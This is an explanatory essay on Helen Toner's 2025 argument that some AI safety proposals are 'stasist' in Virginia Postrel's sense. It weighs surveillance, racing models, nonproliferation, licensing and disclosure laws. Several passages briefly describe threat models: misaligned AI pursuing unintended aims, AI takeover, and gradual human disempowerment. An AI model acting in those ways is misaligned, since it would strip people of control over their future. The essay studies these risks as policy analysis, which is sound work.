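# Helen Toner's 2025 essay "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI"

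## Helen Toner, Virginia Postrel and the dispute over AI safety

Helen Toner, an Australian researcher on AI policy, published the essay "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" on 12 May 2025 in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. AI Frontiers ran the same text that day as *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. AI safety means both the effort to keep very capable AI systems from causing catastrophes and the loose community of researchers, funders and campaigners who work on it. Toner thinks critics have been attacking that community for the wrong things. She borrows a distinction from the American journalist Virginia Postrel, who in 1998 divided political opinion into a camp that trusts open-ended trial and error ("dynamism") and a camp that wants stability and control ("stasis"). Toner argues that some AI safety proposals belong with the second camp. She also thinks that the dangers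 behind those proposals are real, and that superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all kinds of intellectual work, could itself end the open future that Postrel's dynamists want.

Toner comes from the AI safety field. She was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much AI safety work, then lived in Beijing, studying the Chinese AI industry. In 2019 she helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the wiki entry *Helen Toner*. When the essay came out, she was CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants. CSET made her interim head from 2 September 2025, according to its notice *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and its *Helen Toner* page now lists her as Executive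 Director.

Most people outside the field know Toner for helping to remove Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in November 2023, when she sat on its board. He returned within days, and she left the board. Some of Altman's supporters believed the dismissal was a plot by people who wanted to slow AI down. Toner addresses readers who still believe this in the essay's first footnote, where she repeats that the board fired him because he was "not consistently candid".

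### Two charges against AI safety

The OpenAI affair came during a dispute over AI safety that had been running since the spring. In March 2023, many public figures, including AI specialists, signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI development. In *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen called the petition the probable high point of the AI safety movement, but also a bad idea that got nowhere.

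Its opponents mostly made one of two accusations. One was that AI safety people are against technology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this accusation in a June 2023 essay, reported by SiliconANGLE (2023), that described fear of AI as a moral panic of the kind Luddites bring to every new invention. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) listed "existential risk" among the names for a six-decade campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life". He also wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder.

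The other accusation was "safetyism", the wish to eliminate risk regardless of the trade-offs. Critics were applying the word to AI worries by April 2023, when RealClearBooks published *Against Safetyism* (2023), which treats the doomsday scenarios as science fiction based on questionable and often anthropomorphic assumptions. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber made the charge more sharply in their 2024 book *Boom*. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), they complain that "AI safetyism" dominates Silicon Valley, and that the obsession with aligning AI to human aims could hold back progress so badly that it becomes an existential risk itself.

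Cowen's position was milder. In a 2024 column that The Irish Times ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, he wrote that the AI safety movement had died that May and that the real work of making AI safer had just begun. His claim that the movement had died was premature, but his critique is the closest to Toner's conclusion because he objects to the movement's method and wants people to make AI safe by using it.

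Toner thinks it is wrong to call AI safety people anti-technology or risk-averse. The ones she knows are nerdy early adopters who admire the industrial revolution. The community also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and its members like to reason in expected value, weighing each possible outcome by its probability. People who think this way are happy to back a long shot if the payoff is big enough, and Toner compares their habits to those of venture capitalists.

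Toner's first answer rests on personal acquaintance, so an outsider can't really check it, though it is easy to believe of a field in which many people have worked for the companies that build the most capable models. Her second answer seems weaker, because expected-value reasoning does not make people bold in general. If one possible outcome is human extinction, even a small probability of it can outweigh everything else in the calculation, so the same reasoning that supports a long-shot investment will support extreme caution about AI. Toner has shown that AI safety people are not timid by temperament, but Hobart and Huber could accept that and keep their main point, which concerns the effect of all this caution on progress.

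Toner would probably not mind, since she has plenty of criticisms of AI safety herself. She objects to the two accusations because they are "awkward fits" for the argument people are trying to have. Something in these proposals does irritate critics, and she thinks Postrel found the right name for it.

### Postrel's contrast

Toner took her framework from Postrel, a writer her critics already admired. Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst on the other side of the AI safety dispute, told her to read Postrel. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) had catalogued what they saw as the extreme rhetoric of the AI scare. Andreessen also names Postrel among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

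Virginia Postrel was the editor of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, when her book *The Future and Its Enemies* appeared in November 1998. Its first chapter begins with a debate on CNN's *Crossfire* in early 1995 between Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing anti-technology activist, and the conservative host Pat Buchanan. The two men spent the programme agreeing, because both feared the high-tech economy and wanted the government to bring back the old world of work. Postrel concluded that the important division was no longer between left and right but over how people felt about a future that nobody controls.

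Postrel defines stasis as "a regulated, engineered world", whose supporters value stability and control. Dynamism is "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition". By this she means evolution through variation, feedback and adaptation, and feedback includes telling people that their new idea is no good. In *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done*, a 2022 blog post, she names learning as the central dynamist value. Some reviewers misread dynamism as enthusiasm for anything new. A writer in the *Mises Review* protested that some changes are good and others bad, so asking people whether they favour change as such is a silly question. The complaint still has some force, because a preference for learning by trial and error does not settle which trials are too dangerous to run, and that matters a good deal for AI.

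The preference rests on the claim that knowledge is scattered among a society's members, much of it in forms they could not write down, so no central authority can collect enough of it to plan well. The economist Lynne Kiesling traces this claim to Friedrich Hayek in *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024). Interviewed for C-SPAN's programme on *The Future and Its Enemies* (1999), Postrel said that planners picture knowledge as a Los Angeles palm, with one thick trunk that everybody shares and a few fronds of detail at the top, while she pictures a spreading elm, with most of the tree in its branches.

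Postrel's best example is a failed rating system. In the 1990s Congress wanted television programmes to carry ratings so that a device in the set, the V-chip, could block violent ones from children. Everyone in the debate agreed that the system must not block *Schindler's List*, a serious film that contains violence and nudity. But *Schindler's List* became the first network broadcast to receive the rating that would have blocked it from children. People could tell the difference between that film and an action movie, but they could not write a rule that captured it. Postrel concludes that society-wide rules should be few and general, and leave people room to act on what they know. She summarises this in five "dynamist rules", which Toner later tries applying to AI policy.

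Toner illustrates the contrast with trade and immigration, the two issues on which Postrel had predicted new alliances as early as 1990. Free traders are dynamists, and they are opposed by a coalition whose right wing worries about national sovereignty and whose left wing worries about social justice. As evidence, Postrel cites a 1994 letter against the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, signed by Buchanan, Rifkin, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the feminist Gloria Steinem and the anti-feminist Phyllis Schlafly. On immigration, some of those who wanted lower numbers feared foreigners and others feared population growth. In 1998 members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, voted by 60 per cent to 40 against calling for a cut in immigration. The founder of Earth Day was among the proposal's supporters.

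These cases help Toner's argument because they show people with incompatible politics favoring the same remedy, so a critic can object to the remedy without deciding whose side its supporters are on. Postrel also says explicitly that her division between dynamists and stasists is different from the one between technophiles and technophobes, so a person can love technology and still be a stasist.

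### Reactionaries and technocrats

A distinction that Toner leaves out explains how this is possible. Postrel describes two kinds of stasist who would once have been enemies. Reactionaries value stability and want to preserve an existing order or restore a lost one, such as the peasant village of green theorists or the steel towns that Buchanan mourned. Technocrats accept change as long as someone controls it and makes it follow a plan. Her favourite example of the technocratic view is Bill Clinton's campaign promise of a "bridge to the twenty-first century". The slogan sounds forward-looking, but experts design a bridge in advance to link two known points, and nobody can move it once it is built.

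Andreessen in effect accuses AI safety people of being reactionaries, but the ideas Toner objects to are nearly all technocratic. They include worldwide surveillance to guard against ruinous inventions, a preference for having very few leading AI projects, and government licences for training the most advanced models. Many supporters of these ideas expect enormous benefits from AI and want someone to direct its development, and none of them is trying to bring back the world before computers.

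Toner changes a word in one of her quotations from Postrel, which obscures how closely Postrel's idea of technocracy fits the proposals in question. She quotes Postrel as writing that "[Stasism] does not allow such turbulence", and that it makes people with new ideas justify them to boards and commissions. In the book, the sentence begins with "Technocracy". The substitution does no harm to Toner's argument and spares new readers an extra term, but it leaves out her best reply to the anti-technology charge. She answers the charge by vouching for her friends, when she could have said that Postrel has a category for people who like technology and want to manage it, and that this category covers the proposals.

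It would also have let her use an argument of Postrel's that does not depend on anyone's motives. Postrel writes that technocrats build the machinery that reactionaries then use. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration stopped most sales of silicone breast implants because their makers had not shown them to be safe. Postrel thinks there is no evidence of serious harm, and she credits the decision partly to campaigners who disapproved of the implants. Whether or not she is right about implants, the worry also applies to AI. An agency with the power to approve new technology can end up serving people who want less of it, even if its founders did not.

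### Two claims at once

Toner says she wrote the essay to make it easier to keep two points in mind at once. The first is that some of the AI safety community's policies, and some of its "vibes", are stasist, meaning that they put control and stability ahead of freedom, exploration and decentralised adaptation. She adds that AI safety is not stasist by nature and that parts of the community were already moving away from such ideas.

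The second claim is that superhuman AI itself threatens a dynamic future. People could use it to seize power and keep it. AI systems could take over, perhaps because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Or humanity could gradually hand over its decisions to AI until it had no control left. For these outcomes to count as threats to dynamism, Toner has to add human agency as a condition, because Postrel says little directly about who gets to take part in the creating and competing. On Toner's terms, an economy of brilliant machine inventors would not count as dynamism if people were dead or powerless.

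The second claim challenges the weakest point in Postrel's scheme, which is its treatment of mistakes. Postrel asks whether we see mistakes as permanent disasters or as "the correctable by-products of experimentation", and she plainly expects a dynamist to choose the second. That is a good answer for doughnut shops and computers, but if a mistake with superhuman AI killed everyone, or left a small group in power for good, nobody would be alive, or free, to correct it. Toner accepts this, replying "I don't disagree" when she imagines AI safety readers objecting that dynamism can't help people once they are dead.

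Toner's two claims are connected because she judges both the dangers of AI and the measures to prevent them by their effect on dynamism. Catastrophic misuse or misalignment would end dynamism. A scheme that prevented them by permanently putting AI in a few hands could very possibly end it too, and she writes that if we get through the danger by massively concentrating power, "we haven't succeeded". A reader who worries only about the preventive measures ends up near Andreessen, while one who worries only about the dangers of AI may come to accept a surveillance state.

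The essay reads better as a reassessment by someone who still has the same worries, not a change of sides, though her history with OpenAI could suggest otherwise. In an earlier post, written with Postrel in mind but without naming her, Toner had already criticised attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (August 2024), Arnold and Toner urged two feuding camps of AI critics to work together on the policies they shared, which is advice for people who want regulation to succeed. According to CSET, she testified to a House subcommittee in the same month as the essay on how to improve security and transparency around the most advanced American models. In August 2026 she was on Australian television discussing fears that AI capabilities are outrunning the safeguards.

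## The AI safety proposals that Toner calls stasist

Toner gives five examples of stasism in AI safety, ranging from a thought experiment about worldwide surveillance to a question that people in the field like to ask each other. Her case is much stronger against some than against others.

### The urn and the black ball

Toner calls *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, her least favourite paper of all time on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. Bostrom thanks her in the paper for comments. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided the black ones through luck.

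His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would work out the method. Confiscating the world's glass would take too long, and in the meantime a few extortionists and nihilists would destroy cities.

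Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or something equally bad.

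Bostrom considers surveillance mainly for cases like the easy bomb, where small groups can cause mass destruction with widely available materials. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred by the threat of punishment. That would be over 8,000 people today, and the police would have to catch each one beforehand. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. For dangers from states tempted to strike first, or from millions of small polluters, he relies mostly on stronger global governance.

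Toner describes a black ball as anything that would destroy civilisation, then quotes Bostrom's sentence that a general capacity to handle "inventions of this type" would require worldwide surveillance. In Bostrom's summary, "this type" refers to discoveries that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, a restriction that Toner's quotation omits. He then recommends narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology labs.

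Bostrom writes that mass surveillance and global governance together would protect against a wide range of dangers, and calls this "a considerable reason in favor" of creating them. He argues for building the surveillance system in advance, because the warning might come only hours before the attack, though he admits that "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often misread Bostrom on surveillance, but understates his position by insisting that he ties it only to a pandemic weapon that could kill billions.

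He does treat the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false, and he says the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, but he mentions one that Postrel could have raised, that a world government might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

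Toner allows that Bostrom may only have been exploring possibilities. She objects more to the paper's influence, and to a widespread feeling in AI safety that top-down control is the only answer to a sufficiently dangerous technology. People often ask her what the alternative is, and she replies in a footnote that if black balls are real, humanity is probably finished anyway. She adds that AI safety people fixate on solutions to black-ball problems without seeming to care how bad those solutions would be if there are no black balls. She also suspects that many dangerous inventions are dark grey, with risks that depend on how society works, so it would be a mistake to presume they are black.

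Her opening concession is weak. Bostrom's point is that a vulnerable world could survive with enough policing, and she doesn't explain why it couldn't. The complaint about worlds without black balls is much better. Universal surveillance would cost people their privacy, and perhaps their political freedom, whatever the urn contains, while the benefit comes only if it contains a black ball. The remark about grey balls probably matters most for AI, since the damage that a hacking tool can do depends on how quickly people repair their software. (David Manheim, who responded to Toner, would replace the urn model altogether.)

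### Fewer rivals

Many people in AI safety have assumed that the world is safer with few leading AI projects, perhaps only one. Developers in a race may skimp on precautions, and two rivals can agree to slow down more easily than ten. A regulator would also have fewer companies to watch. Toner's example of this view is a short paper that presents a mathematical model of the worry about racing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success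 at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

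*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that number comes out above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk.

So having fewer teams does help in this model. But enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so halving enmity helps exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and sharing discoveries as well as merging projects.

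More teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a low *μ* of 1, the paper's formulas give a 56 per cent risk with two teams and 72 per cent with five. But at a *μ* of 5, where skill matters far more than risk-taking, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. The sentence that Toner quotes from the paper's introduction leaves out this exception.

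Toner's own objection is about what happens if the plan works. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, later in 2025 that she saw the logic of having fewer projects, but asked "Then what?" A very small number of people would hold an incredibly powerful technology, and she thinks such arrangements have usually gone badly for everyone else. The 2013 model doesn't cover this period, because it ends when the winner's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues assign payoffs to the teams but not to the rest of humanity, and they count a working AI as a success no matter what the winner does with it.

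Toner doubts that either concentration or maximum diffusion of the technology is the solution, so she calls her view the more pessimistic one. When her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered what to do if both risks were medium, she answered that both might be high. How much concentration someone will accept depends on how likely they think loss of control is, and informed people disagree enormously about that.

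### Nonproliferation and adaptation buffers

Her objection to nonproliferation is more practical, and she has worked it out in more detail. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which Toner published in April 2025, a month before the essay on dynamism, sets out the reasoning she opposes. According to this argument, AI is getting better at coding and science, and may eventually make it much easier to hack power grids or release new bioweapons. Some people will try, and society can't reliably stop them, so the only way to manage the risk is to keep such models from spreading. Toner accepts all of this except the conclusion. She argues against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to track advanced chips, lock away the trained parameters of models that people could misuse, and build in technical safeguards.

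The problem, as Toner sees it, is that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, but once somebody has built a system with a given capability, the cost of matching it falls fast. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives some of the reasons. Many of the best models rely on simple techniques and freely available data, so the technical barriers are often low. A newcomer can also train on the outputs of an existing model, as Stanford researchers did in 2023 when they tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600, though their copy fell short of the original. Leaks are even faster. Users posted Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its restricted release.

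Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for a task that needed a world-class cluster to run on a gaming chip in a laptop. This makes the most advanced models much easier to regulate than a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. A government can watch the most advanced models by concentrating on a few giant computing clusters, but to keep everyone away from a fixed capability, it has to police more machines every year.

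She compares this with nuclear weapons, where nonproliferation has worked fairly well because a bomb takes a lot of highly enriched uranium. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. They would intrude on more and more people while catching a smaller share of the bomb-makers.

Toner would instead use the "adaptation buffer", the time between foreseeing that a dangerous capability will become widely available and the point when it does. She wants governments, companies and others to use that time to build defences, many of which have little to do with AI. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to make vaccines quickly and help utilities rework their security. Better forecasts and modest delays would both lengthen the buffer, so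 she supports holding back open versions of the newest models for some months or years. She thought in April 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens. Bostrom had similarly noticed that if only specialists can use a black-ball technology at first, the rest of society gets a few years to prepare.

Those years may not be available. Lawfare pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched the results of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months. Toner concedes that if several threats arrive at once, on top of economic and political turmoil, she doesn't like humanity's chances. She would still rather make the most of a short buffer than try to restrict access indefinitely.

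Another problem is that some threats may have no good defence. Wiblin gave the example of engineered pandemics, which could be so hard to fight that prevention is the only option. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the models will spread anyway, so nonproliferation won't work even if there are no defences. She also thinks people overstate how inevitable severe attacks are. She had heard how easy it would be to poison a water supply from a truck, or to make a bomb from things on sale beyond airport security, but she knew of no case of either. The lack of such attacks is reassuring about water supplies, but much less so about a pathogen that could kill billions, because a single attacker would be enough. Toner may be right that Bostrom's remedy would fail in such a case, but hers could fail too.

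Toner acknowledges that buffers also don't help against misalignment. People have often adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience dealing with machines more capable than they are. She therefore stays open to using some of the measures her opponents favor. Export controls on chips can't stop a terrorist with eight processors in a basement, but they could limit who can build the enormous clusters that train frontier models. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation are really worried about AI takeover and have a short delay in mind, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. If she is right, they agree with her more than their public arguments suggest.

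In software, a buffer can be hard to use even when good defences exist. In a 2025 interview for the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Toner called it naive to assume that all will be well because AI helps defenders more than attackers. A teenager in a basement can start using a new model much sooner than thousands of infrastructure operators can update their old code, so she expected a "dangerous transition period" even if defence wins in the end. She therefore cares less about what the most advanced model could do for cyberdefence than about getting finished tools to the people who run water plants and power grids. That seems right, but it also means a buffer is long enough only if the slowest of those operators can update in time.

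### The push for licences

A licensing regime makes developers ask permission, so that the check comes before any harm. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that introduced the idea for advanced models in July 2023, is more cautious about licensing than its reputation suggests. Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, a way to enforce them, and reporting to regulators.

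Licensing was the strictest of the enforcement options, which also included voluntary certification and penalties for breaking the rules. It lets regulators check a company before anything goes wrong instead of punishing it afterwards, which is why governments already license airlines, drug makers and banks. The authors considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model and possibly another to develop one, since thieves could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, before any release. But they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also worried that rules would become fixed too early, that companies would capture the regulator and that incumbents would gain power.

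According to Toner, licensing was for months the standard recommendation of the part of the AI policy world focused on existential risk. Lawfare reported that US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models.

In August 2023 Toner helped to run two workshops on how such a regime could work. She recalls concluding, without surprise, that it was not feasible, "at least at that time". Toner and Timothy Fist, who had been one of the 24 authors, gave the reasons soon afterwards in *Regulating the AI Frontier*. Good practice for managing the risks was still immature, and government agencies lacked expertise. A heavy regulatory burden would also tempt developers to build systems that fell outside the legal definition, much as people split bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Toner and Fist preferred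 to begin with a registry, in which developers would report how much computing power a model used, how it performed in tests and what precautions they were taking.

These are all reasons to delay licensing. Better tests and trained officials would remove two of them, and Toner and Fist explicitly left room for stricter requirements later. But Postrel's objection to boards and commissions would apply even to a competent board. So the workshops give good reason to think licensing was impractical in 2023, but Toner's charge that it was stasist depends entirely on Postrel's argument.

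### "What is your theory of victory?"

Toner's last example is the habit in some AI safety circles of asking people for a "theory of victory", an account of how the world gets safely through the arrival of very advanced AI. This is appealing because someone who can't describe success may spend years on work that doesn't lead to it. Toner agrees that working backwards from a goal is a fine way to think about strategy, but she worries about people fixating on one outcome specified in advance.

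Toner reports that the vast majority of the theories she has heard involve a single project building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. The project might be international, led by the United States, or run by whichever company the speaker considers the good one. People usually put off deciding what should happen after it wins. If her account is fair, this way of thinking leads back to the preference for fewer rivals and leaves the same question unanswered.

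Toner extended this complaint in the interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the AI safety community can reject anything short of a full solution, perhaps because so many of its members trained in mathematics, computer science or philosophy. Wiblin replied that those who insist on a full solution mostly do so because they think loss of control is overwhelmingly likely. Toner would rather have many options ready, and enough information to tell which path the world is on. In her view, success might only mean getting through a period of acute risk.

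The theory of victory is the weakest of her five examples, because such a theory need not end in a fixed state. Her own hope for a world that is "dynamic and open and free" could serve as one. The problem is more with the particular theories people give her than with asking for one.

### Costly, or carelessly costly

Toner argues that these proposals would reduce freedom, privacy or room for experiment, and also that their supporters don't weigh these losses. A proposal can still be right despite such losses if the danger is great enough and nothing less restrictive will work, and she accepts that people who fear extinction may conclude that power should be concentrated. But it bothers her how calmly they reach that conclusion. She told 80,000 Hours that anyone who reaches it should find it terrible, and should then ask how to spread the power out again, what guardrails to put in place and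 what evidence would justify the trade.

The charge of carelessness fits some of Toner's targets better than others. Anderljung and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of licensing at length, so it applies at most to people who took up their idea and dropped the caveats. Bostrom leaves most of the drawbacks of surveillance out of his argument, but he says so and adds that a final judgement would have to include them. Armstrong and colleagues leave the harms of concentrated power out of their model entirely. That is reasonable in an eight-page paper about racing, but much less so in a policy that relies on the paper. Someone who still wants a single AI project can answer the charge without lowering their estimate of the danger from AI, but they would have to explain how the project would give up its power afterwards.

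## What a dynamist approach to AI safety would require

Asking how a victorious AI project would give up its power only makes sense if the goal goes beyond surviving AI. Toner judges AI policy by its effect on dynamism, and she considers preventing the worst outcomes "only the first step". People would then need to find a new equilibrium that leaves room for decentralised experiment and risk-taking. Toner thinks this equilibrium could resemble today's liberal democracies and their fairly free markets, but will more likely differ from them as much as they differ from feudalism.

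Toner admits that aiming for dynamism may not be very different from aiming for "human flourishing" or "democracy". She prefers Postrel's word because it is more explicit about the downsides. A decentralised world is messy, and people who take risks sometimes fail.

### Who has to be free to act

Toner bases her condition that people must keep their agency on an inference from Postrel's book. She thinks Postrel would not celebrate a world in which wealthy corporations invent and compete while most people can't take part.

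Some of the threats Toner lists, such as an attack that wrecks civilisation or a dictator who shuts out every rival, would end dynamism even under Postrel's original definition. The agency condition matters for AI takeover and for gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand over their decisions, because a great deal of creation and competition could continue in both cases.

Postrel's definition doesn't clearly exclude a thriving economy in which AI systems trade, invent things and criticise each other's designs while the humans are all dead. In *The Bonds of Life*, a Reason article she adapted from her book, she praises contract law for treating the parties as an abstract A and B, "colorless, odorless, and timeless". A and B could just as well be two computer programs. Toner writes in a footnote that without the agency condition, dynamism leads to what Bostrom called "a Disneyland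 with no children". The condition excludes the AI economy because no humans are left alive in it.

The case where humans are alive but powerless is harder to judge. Postrel objects to shutting people out, and cites the economist Hernando de Soto, whose team found that opening a small garment factory legally in Peru took 289 days and 11 permits, and cost 32 times the monthly minimum living wage. In Peru the law kept people out, but in a machine economy the law might let everyone compete and people might still lose every time because they were slower and more expensive. Postrel wants a system with no guaranteed winners, but she doesn't guarantee the losers anything, so Toner's condition goes a good deal further than the book she draws it from.

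She also doesn't say how much agency people need, or how many of them need it. This matters most for gradual disempowerment, which could come about through choices that a dynamist would normally protect. Toner gave 80,000 Hours the example of battlefield management, where the faster side has a huge advantage, so each side has a reason to give its AI more autonomy. Each army that does so may be acting sensibly on what it knows. Stopping them all would probably take a treaty that overrides their separate judgements, a rather stasist remedy. Toner doesn't say whether decentralised choice or human agency should give way in such a case.

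### Postrel's five rules

Postrel offers five characteristics of good rules, and Toner uses them to look for policies. In plain words, with Postrel's own examples from Reason, dynamist rules do the following:

1. They let people act on what they know. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, spent over a decade working out a rota for their fishing sites. Officials could not have designed it without going fishing themselves.
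2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container can hold chainsaws or Barbie dolls, and moves from train to ship without anyone unpacking it.
3. They let people make clear, lasting promises that others can enforce. De Soto imagines owning a button-making machine in Lima and having a friend with sales contacts. Because they can't enforce a deal to split the proceeds, the friend goes into business with a relative who makes worse buttons.
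4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback. Anyone may attack an idea or try to outdo it, and nobody gets to experiment without facing the consequences of failure.
5. They let people create more specific rules of their own, which compete with each other. Universities can have strict codes or loose ones because students choose where to go and can leave.

Toner finds that several existing ideas in AI policy fit a dynamist approach. She says transparency and whistleblower protection give people information to act on, make it easier to hold companies to their commitments, and help critics. Third-party audits also support credible commitments, and she thinks they could count as a nested framework. Open models let many more people use, test and study AI, so in her view they help people act on their own knowledge and support criticism.

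Toner doesn't match anything to the rule about generic units, though open models look like an obvious candidate, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model and build it into something its makers never imagined. But the developer can't take a model back once people have downloaded it, so Toner makes an exception for the most advanced models, where she wants "precautionary friction" before an open release. She suggested to 80,000 Hours a delay of six, 12 or 18 months, during which the developer can test the model and still withdraw it or add safeguards. She has also signed on to the ATOM Project, the researcher Nathan Lambert's campaign for better American open models. She sees no conflict between these positions, because a country can have excellent open models without its companies openly releasing their very best ones.

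Toner also recommends differential technological development, which means building technologies that protect people from the dangers of other technologies. She says she can't easily map it onto the five rules, probably because the rules concern how people may act, while differential development concerns what they should build. It also requires someone to judge in advance which technologies are protective, which conflicts with Postrel's distrust of "technocrats who want to pick winners". The conflict is milder if many separate funders each back their own guess.

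### A licence and a disclosure law compared

Toner applies the rules only to measures she likes, so it is hard to tell from her essay whether they rule anything out. As an illustration that neither she nor Postrel gives, suppose one law requires developers to get an agency's permission before training a very large model. A second law lets them train whatever they like, but requires them to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they found, and forbids them from misleading anyone about it.

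| Postrel's rule | Licensing regime | Disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on one's own knowledge | The developer has to persuade officials who know less about the model | The developer decides, and outsiders can act on what it publishes |
| Generic units | Officials define which models need a licence and which tests count | Officials still define which models the law covers, but a bad definition mostly costs paperwork |
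| Enforceable commitments | Strong, if the agency can revoke the licence | Strong only if the law penalises broken promises |
| Criticism and competition | Newcomers wait for approval, and established companies may influence the standard | Newcomers can start at once, and critics have evidence to work with |
| Nested, competing rules | Everyone meets one standard | Developers write their own policies, which others can compare |

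Postrel's examples fit both columns. Her example of bad licensing is the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon, who moved to New York in 1966 and learned he had to pass a state test in finger waving and reverse pincurling. He complained that nobody had used these techniques since silent film. A safety test written into an AI licence could go out of date much faster. On disclosure, Postrel quotes the technology writer Esther Dyson, who thought online providers should label themselves honestly and then do what they promise. The second law requires much the same of AI developers.

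The disclosure law does better on every rule except the one about commitments, but the rules measure only how much room a law leaves for experiment, not how much harm it prevents. Postrel's examples also tend to involve people who can go elsewhere. A customer who gets a bad haircut can find another salon, but someone who catches an engineered disease never agreed to the developer's safety policy and couldn't opt out of it. The main reason to require a licence is that an agency can refuse permission before anyone gets hurt, and the table leaves this out. So the five rules are a good way to find out how much licensing restricts experiment, but they can't show that it restricts too much.

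### Disclosure and audit laws in late 2026

Several American states have since adopted measures from Toner's list. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The act also bars companies from punishing covered employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of legal violations, and new AI risks often involve no violation.

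New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they can operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is a bit like a licence, but the statement mainly covers names, addresses and owners, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

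These laws fit Toner's mapping less well on public disclosure. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests, and New York's office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. Secrecy may be sensible when a report describes a security hole, but it means officials learn much more than the outside critics Postrel wanted to protect.

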